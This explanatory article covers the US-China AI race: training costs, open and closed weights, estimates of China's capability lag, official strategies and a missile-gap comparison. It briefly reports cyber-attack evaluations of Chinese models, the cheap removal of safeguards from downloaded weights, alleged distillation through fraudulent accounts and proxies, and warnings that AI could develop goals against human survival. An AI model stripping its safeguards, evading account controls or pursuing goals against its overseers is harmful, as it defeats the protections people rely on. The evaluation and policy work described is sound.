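# The AI race between the United States and China, and who will own advanced AI

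## What is the AI race between the United States and China, and what is there to share?

The AI race is the common name for the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI). Politicians and company heads use the phrase to cover building the most capable systems, using them in the economy, selling them abroad and fighting wars with them. The competitors are the two governments and a handful of large technology companies, most of them American. The rest of the world mostly buys from one side or the other. The other half of the subject is therefore what the leaders could share with everyone else, and what a country would actually have once it received it.

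### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network. Training software produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the network's errors.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of building an AI model. Developers first gather text, pictures and other data from across the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, they run this data through the network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff and contractors refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers, which takes less computing but a lot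 of skilled labour. Finally, engineers build the model into a product with a chat window, filters and web access.

Developing AI takes data, researchers and compute, the processing power that chips in data centres supply. The finished model also uses compute every time somebody asks it a question. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's stock of compute in May 2026 at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Frontier companies were using less than half of it.

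The cost depends on what one counts. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models it did not release. A competitor who can see which ideas worked may skip much of this exploration and so spend much less than the leader.

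Spending has climbed steeply since. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projected that the largest models would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Sums this large explain why so few organisations try to build such models, although they also pay for running models for customers and so are not the cost of a single model.

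A model's developer decides who may hold its weights. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and customers use the model through an app or a software connection (an API). With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, alter them and run them on their own hardware. David Edelman, a former White House technology official who spoke on Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), compares the closed model to a restaurant and the open one to a recipe. The comparison shows why only the closed model's customers depend on the developer to run it, but it overstates what many open-weight models provide. As Edelman also points out, a developer can publish the weights and keep back the training data. Users can then run and alter the model, but they could not recreate it from scratch.

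### Four contests under one name

Brookings asked Edelman and Kyle Chan, its specialist in Chinese technology, whether "race" was the right word. Both said no because it oversimplifies, but Edelman added that people on both sides believe in the race. The word covers at least four contests, and a country can lead in one while trailing in another.

The contest to build the most capable system is the one that most resembles a race. Its supposed finish line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a human can, or beyond that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all such tasks. (American officials have recently used the second term more loosely. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule on "super intelligence (SI) chips", its term for what are usually called AI chips.) Transformer's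 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in Washington, after ChatGPT appeared, adopted the idea that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals.

If that idea is right, the other three contests hardly matter, but if rivals can always catch up within months, finishing first brings only a few months of better products. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) calls AI "first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, but also observes that open models keep closing the gap to the frontier within months. Both claims can be true only if some future lead of a few months turns out to be unlike all the earlier ones.

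Putting AI to use across an economy has no finish line. China's top planning body, Transformer reports, has likened AI to the steam engine and electricity, and a country did not need to invent either in order to grow rich from it. Who is ahead here is surprisingly hard to say. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from a Washington think tank, sets three surveys side by side:

| Survey | What it counted | China | United States |
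|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among respondents (Greater China, North America) | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

The disagreement is unsurprising because some surveys count a firm as a user if only a few employees use a chatbot. China has a much clearer lead in factory robots, with about 2,027,000 in operation in 2024 compared with 394,000 in the United States. But factory robots do not necessarily contain the kind of AI discussed here.

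The United States and China compete to sell other countries the AI stack, which is the chips, data centres, models and applications that AI users need. David Sacks, when he was the White House's AI chief, defined winning as an outcome in which "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". By this definition, selling an advanced chip to a Chinese buyer can count as a success, because the buyer keeps using American technology. For someone who cares about reaching AGI first, the same sale helps China compete. Transformer reports that American companies are split in this way, with Nvidia wanting to sell widely and Anthropic wanting tighter export controls, the government rules that forbid such sales or require a licence for them.

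Finally, AI already provides some military advantage. Späth reports that American planners used the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which drew on Anthropic's Claude model, to select over 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. His figures do not show how many of those targets were the right ones. Armies also do not always need a frontier model. Ukrainian drones with small on-board computers can lock onto a moving target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. Cheap hardware and quick integration help here, and having the best model does not guarantee either.

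### States compete, and so do companies

In the United States, private companies build the frontier models with private money. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all of which belong to American companies. An American laboratory's closest rival will therefore often be another American laboratory. Chan describes a race among these developers to reach AGI first, and attributes the enormous spending on data centres to that race. In China the state directs more of the development, though companies there also compete with one another for customers.

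The contest between states is also useful to companies, and Transformer has collected examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the story was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's advice on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

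This is good evidence about motives but weak evidence about the race itself, since a self-serving claim can still be true. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, funded some of the think tanks that shaped policy on China under President Biden, so the article is not independent of the dispute.

Companies also have business ties that cross national lines. Airbnb uses Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service, and CSIS counts 286 Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges. Edelman says American firms tell him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese open models but do so because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. That is hearsay from one well-placed person, but Airbnb's use of Qwen is consistent with it.

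### A short chronology

- 2017: China's State Council publishes a national AI plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader by 2030.
- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model on the day Donald Trump returns to office.
- July 2025: The White House publishes an AI Action Plan that speaks of a race for "global dominance".
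- August 2025: Beijing sets out its AI+ initiative for spreading AI through the economy.
- March 2026: China releases its 15th Five-Year Plan, with a cautious line on exploring paths to general AI.
- May 2026: Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: The two presidents meet again, in Washington.
- 16 November 2026: The US Commerce Department files a rule against remote use of restricted chips through data centres in third countries.
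- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, at a summit of Pacific economies.

The last two entries fell on the same day, as the chip rule came into force on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, according to a law firm's note, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The presidents' earlier meetings had already produced an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together so that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

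### Access, capability, income and control

"Sharing AI" is as vague a phrase as "AI race". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) noticed that companies which promised to "democratise" the technology meant different things by it, and sorted these into four things to share: use, development, profits and governance.

- Access is the use of a model. A nurse in a village clinic asks a chatbot on her phone about the side effects of a drug.
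- Capability is the means to run or build a model. A university downloads an open-weight model, installs it on its own servers and adapts it to the local language.
- Income is the money that AI earns. A household receives a yearly payment from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies.
- Control is a say over what a model does and who may use it. A regulator can hold back a new model until it has passed a safety test.

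Access has spread furthest, though very unevenly. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. A country that has access to a model but cannot run it is still exposed. At the 2026 Munich Security Conference, Edelman heard European officials worry about what would happen if all their companies relied on an American model and Washington or the supplier switched it off.

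A country that downloads an open-weight model can't have its access to that model cut off, but it doesn't become a developer. Edelman estimates that running such a model takes anything from a personal computer to a cluster of chips worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, whereas building a frontier model costs the billions described above. The country can do as it likes with its own copy, but it can't control what the developer trains next, whether the next version will be open, or what a hostile neighbour does with the same model.

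A government might draw dividends from an AI company and still have no influence over its decisions, while its citizens cannot afford the company's products. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis compare sharing resources, access and proceeds between countries. They judge that sharing proceeds gives the recipient the most flexibility, but doubt that it would satisfy governments that want to help develop the technology. They also warn that sharing access can make the recipient dependent on the supplying state, which may later exploit that dependence.

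Public control over AI can even reduce access to it, because, as Seger and colleagues point out, the public might vote to restrict it. Their example is drug-discovery software, which a malicious user could use to design poisons. A community might reasonably let only a few licensed researchers use the software and still distribute the resulting medicines to everyone who needs them.

The four also differ in whether the giver can take them back. A supplier can cut off access in an afternoon, and a government can stop a payment, but a developer can't take back model weights once others have copied them. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved case by case. Seger and colleagues record that within about a week the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network, where anyone could copy them.

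## How far apart are the two countries?

The best American models are roughly half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones on most tests. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of its capability index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from an American developer, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. The United States also has far more AI chips and private investment, but China generates more than twice as much electricity and has about five times as many factory robots.

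### Chips, money, electricity and people

The table below combines several surveys, and some of the figures are now old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much AI computing power each country hosts. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted private investment, and Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2025* covered electricity. The *Global AI Talent Tracker*, from the think tank MacroPolo, covered researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. The robot figures are the ones CSIS gave, and the model scores come from Epoch AI's index.

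| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a leading model from April 2026 | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 151.6 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Share of AI supercomputer capacity, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Private AI investment, 2024 | $109.1 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Electricity generated, 2024 | about 4,400 TWh | about 10,000 TWh |
| Leading AI researchers, by place of work, 2022 | 42% | 28% |
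| Leading AI researchers, by country of first degree, 2022 | 18% | 47% |
| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 394,000 | 2,027,000 |

The figure for computing power is the least reliable, because the survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total. The investment figures probably exaggerate the American advantage, since they leave out most of what the Chinese state spends. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes Chinese developers as operating at heavy losses, supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power.

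Spare electricity is only useful to a developer that has chips to run, and China is short of advanced chips. The researcher figures show how much the American industry has relied on people who took their first degrees in China, but they are four years old, so they are weak evidence of where those people work now. The surveys in the previous section give conflicting results on which country is ahead in industrial use.

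The shortage of compute shows in how much Chinese companies use to train their models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, is about 11 times as high, though Epoch AI labels that number speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on the index, close to GPT-5's 150.0. Developers keep improving their methods, so anyone who starts later needs less compute for the same result, but copying may also have helped.

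### Turning test scores into months

Measuring how many months one model is behind another requires a scale that covers models from different dates. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it finds the best open-weight model available, then finds the most recent date when the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

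Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, for example, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release, and the lag grew by a day every day until a better open model came out.

The estimated gap depends a lot on how one treats the scores' margins of error. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled test results, and counts the trailing model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. By this rule, the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average between January and late May 2026. The lag rises to six months if the trailing model's score must be higher than the leader's.

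A cruder estimate divides the average gap in that period, 8 points, by the frontier's rate of progress, which Epoch AI has found to be about 14 points a year since September 2024. This gives a gap of about seven months. The headline figure of four months is the smallest of the three estimates, and Epoch AI warns that it may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose problems their developers cannot practise on, and American laboratories do not always release their best models.

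*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their problems private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy may perform worse than the original.

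### Why an open-weight lag is not a Chinese lag

Epoch AI's four-month figure measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, regardless of country. Some American models are open-weight, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the open-closed lag would fall to zero, but China would be no closer to the frontier. The lag would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, however good those models were. In 2026 the open-closed lag resembles the gap between the two countries only because the strongest open models are Chinese.

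The same problem affects an estimate from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests how well models can break into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

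AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 in this test, and Opus 4.5 was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier, so the range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates how far behind it is. AISI warns against using these results to judge skills other than hacking.

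Measuring the gap in months leaves out price. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For a customer with a lot of routine work, that difference may matter more than five months of progress.

### What American government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, compares the two countries directly. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months.

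CAISI borrows its method from school examinations, where a statistician can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits these values to all its results, weighting the five subject areas equally, and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek V4's. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

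The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement with DeepSeek. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored within about three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones that favoured DeepSeek. A developer reporting its own results has more freedom to choose which tests to include.

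This is still one government's choice of tests, and critics have objected to it. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, argues that PortBench and CAISI's version of an abstract-reasoning test have a huge effect on the total. It also faults both CAISI and Epoch AI for testing models with very simple tools, when programmers use the models in products such as Claude Code that help with long tasks. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. It cites an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant gap while CAISI's shows a widening one. This is a fair objection to the trend, but a much weaker objection to the claim that China is behind, since both indexes put American models ahead.

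CAISI's next result, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), also showed a smaller gap. It placed the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of about six months, and level with Opus 4.6 on hacking, a lag of about four months. The four-month figure agrees with AISI's results on short tasks. The lag evidently differs by skill as well as by model.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how much such measures can differ. It was the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was well behind the best American models at hacking. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the program, while the best American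 models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. It did complete the simulated company attack in one run out of ten, which makes it a risk to small firms with weak defences.

### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The newer figures are mostly at the upper end of the summer's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months in September on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October it put GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking, six to seven months behind. Both figures compare open models with closed ones. In late November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

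By contrast, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the performance gap was around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but the figure could be accurate even if China lags by half a year. When two models approach full marks on a test, as with the mathematics scores above, the gap between them has to shrink, even if they are far apart on harder problems.

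The House committees dispute the idea that Chinese models are safely six months behind in hacking. They cite a September report by an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model from five months earlier that was considered too dangerous for general release. A five-month gap does little to refute the six-month estimate. The committees have a stronger case that the lag isn't safe, because anyone can download the Chinese model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

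### What a few months are worth

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leader is improving. One way to measure this is to track the length of the tasks a model can complete unaided, counted in the time a human expert would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, a leader who is *m* months ahead can handle tasks 2^(*m*/*d*) times as long as the follower can.

In early 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models can manage was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a four-month lead means the leader's model can manage tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's, and a seven-month lead means about 2.8 times as long. If the follower's model can manage a one-hour task, the leader's can manage one of about 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes.

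The result is sensitive to the doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated eight months in December 2025, which would make the leader's tasks only 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the follower's. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the 4.7-month trend, with some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded. The capability gap can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same or shrinks.

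### Distillation and the meaning of a lead

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Companies do this legitimately with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A developer that distills a rival's model never gets that model's weights and still needs a capable model of its own to train, but it can skip much of the costly exploration the rival did.

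American companies forbid rivals to distill their models, and in 2026 they accused Chinese developers of doing so on a large scale. In February, Anthropic alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The two House committees opened their investigation in April, and their November report concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and that major developers had hidden behind proxy networks and false accounts. The report added that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

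Outsiders can't easily check these allegations because the accusing companies hold the account records. Those companies also compete with the ones they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. Some Chinese developers probably distilled American models, but it is far less clear how much of their progress this explains. A congressional report relies on the vague word "much".

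The test results don't settle it either. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. This is plausible because the public versions of American models block many hacking requests, which leaves fewer good answers to copy. But GLM-5.2 lags less in hacking than it does overall. NDTV reports that some observers took Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies no longer simply copy.

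If the committees are right, the lag partly reflects how long Chinese developers take to copy American capabilities. China could then stay a few months behind almost indefinitely, at much lower cost, but would struggle to get ahead by copying because there would be no better models to copy. American companies could lengthen their lead by closing fraudulent accounts or keeping their best models to themselves. These measures would do little to slow China if its progress comes mostly from its developers' own research. A wider gap over the next year would be consistent with the committees' account, but a shortage of chips would explain it equally well.

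## Are the two governments trying to win the same thing?

The two governments' goals only partly overlap. Both want AI to make their economies richer and their armed forces stronger, and both want other countries to build on their technology. Neither has published a plan aimed at superintelligence in the usual sense of the word. American officials disagree about whether the race is for superintelligence, and outside experts disagree about whether China's leaders want it.

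### What the official texts name as the goal

| Text | Goal | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| China's New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | world leadership in AI by 2030 | no mention |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | "global dominance" through the largest AI ecosystem | no mention |
| China's AI+ initiative, August 2025 | AI in most of the economy by 2030 | no mention |
| China's 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | AI across industry, self-reliance in chips | "explore" paths to it |
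| US government website, autumn 2026 | victory in a "race for Super Intelligence" | uses the word for AI in general |

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares the contest to the space race but names no single achievement, like the moon landing, that would decide it. It predicts that the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set world standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It insists that America must have the most powerful systems, but it also identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main bottleneck. That concern with adoption could also appear in a Chinese plan.

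American wording became harder to interpret on 29 September 2026, when Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, now announces a race for "Super Intelligence", but it says the rewards will go to whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem", which repeats the 2025 argument. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that "Americans invented SI", as reported in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He must have meant AI, since nobody has yet invented superintelligence. The new name is therefore poor evidence that the government is now racing to build AGI. China's foreign ministry responded to the change by saying that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing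 Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

The Chinese texts are mostly about industry. The 2017 plan aimed for a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030. The AI+ initiative set adoption targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the newest Five-Year Plan, up from six in the last one, in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of expert comments on the plan.

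Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, translates the Chinese term as "general-purpose AI" and argues that it refers to a system's range of uses, while American definitions stress human-like intelligence. But Xinhua, the state news agency, used "artificial general intelligence" in its English report *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), so the translation can't settle much. The verb "explore" is more informative, because the plan has concrete programmes for computing, data and robots but only proposes to explore AGI. Costigan also points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, doesn't mention AGI.

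The plan focuses on adoption, but it also has strategic and military aims. Chorzempa notes that it refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition. The defence publisher Janes reports that it also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, meaning the use of AI and autonomous systems throughout the armed forces.

### The case that Beijing wants adoption

Several China specialists told Transformer that Washington has misread Beijing. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Graham Webster of Stanford sees little in Chinese debate of the American "heroic narrative", in which one laboratory crosses a threshold and starts a new era. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, argues that spreading AI through the economy suits China's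 strengths, which include a strong industrial base and plenty of industry-specific data.

Transformer adds that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, as a large state AGI project would require. The Five-Year Plan does include a National Unified Computing Power Network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina forum that it sends work to underused data centres so that China gets more out of its existing chips. This scattered capacity is of little use for training a frontier model, which needs many chips working closely together. However, the plan also proposes to explore "ultra-large" computing clusters, which would be suitable for such training.

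The largest American technology companies also plan to spend far more on AI than Alibaba does. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned $650 billion for 2026. Alibaba's planned spending per year is about a ninth of the average for those four companies.

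This is the weakest part of the case, because Chan attributes much of the difference to export controls and a shortage of capital. A company that can't get enough chips will economise on them whatever it hopes to build. Beijing's decisions when it has a choice are more revealing. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. A government might do this if it expected the race to last ten years, but would be very unlikely to if it expected a decisive race to end within two or three.

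Beijing is capable of a crash programme. Chan compares China's effort to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. But a domestic supply of chips would be just as useful for building AGI later as for running factories now.

### The case that it wants more

Some heads of China's leading AI companies, including Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu of Alibaba, say openly that they want to build AGI. Wu told Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was superintelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the LessWrong contributor jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist, who calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". His own impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but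 not yet superintelligence, though Wu's speech is an exception.

These are the aims of companies, and it's unclear how far the state shares them. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that the government influences firms through subsidies and purchasing rather than telling them which models to build. In the same forum, Ben Murphy of Georgetown University notes that the Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state-funded projects. A company could therefore pursue AGI with public money even if no official had made AGI a national goal, so what Beijing is willing to fund may matter more to a rival government than Beijing's own goals.

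China's leaders had shown interest in AGI before the 2026 plan. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leading body, called for attention to the development of AGI and to its risks.

The argument that China might be pursuing AGI in secret is harder to assess. A government that meant to reach AGI first might well leave that goal out of its published plans, and a secret project might be hard to spot. Chan reports that Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and that another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. A project that took 100,000 of them would use only 8% of the total. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the published plans, but it isn't evidence that a secret project exists, because the same reasoning would apply to any government that kept quiet about its aims.

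### What has changed since the summits

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article may express only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

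It does weaken one argument for the adoption case, that influential people in China don't think about AI in these terms. It is much weaker evidence of what Beijing will do, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason both to hold back and to want to be in charge when it happens.

The meetings between Trump and Xi have done little to change either side's stated goals. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. At the summit, Trump also said the United States would oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI.

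Xi has presented China as the more generous partner. The Daily Jagran reports that he told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He later offered the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform. The offer may be sincere, but it would also encourage those countries to build on Chinese technology. The two governments most clearly want the same thing here, because Washington wants those countries to build on American technology.

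### Washington's two finish lines

Not all of Trump's advisers share the Biden officials' belief that AGI is the finish line. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer. When the White House (2025) announced the Action Plan, Secretary of State Marco Rubio spoke of a world that continues to run on American technology. This is close to David Sacks's definition of winning.

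Others in Washington still care most about the lead at the frontier. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian), a researcher at the think tank GovAI says several people told her during a visit that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down. When she asked how big, nobody had a clear answer. Some politicians reject both goals. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to ban superintelligence.

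Chan told Congress that developers have downloaded more Chinese models than American ones from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. That is a serious loss by Sacks's definition, but it hardly matters to anyone who cares only about AGI.

The Action Plan tries to satisfy both camps by promising the AI stack to every country that joins "America's AI alliance" while denying advanced chips to adversaries. This works only if no adversary is also a customer, and China became both when the United States licensed the sale of H200 chips to it.

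### The missile gap of 1957 to 1961

The United States has misjudged a rival's progress before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Gaither Committee, a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned in November that America could soon be dangerously exposed. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

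The missile gap turned out to be in America's favour. Spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, but from August 1960 satellites covered far more of it. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, when the United States already had dozens. Later accounts put the Soviet number at about four.

Even after learning that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles, Kennedy's government ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles and a large fleet of missile submarines. In 1962 Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his weakness in long-range ones. The Soviet Union then built up its long-range missiles and overtook the United States in number around 1970. The American build-up was probably one reason, so the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead may have helped to create one.

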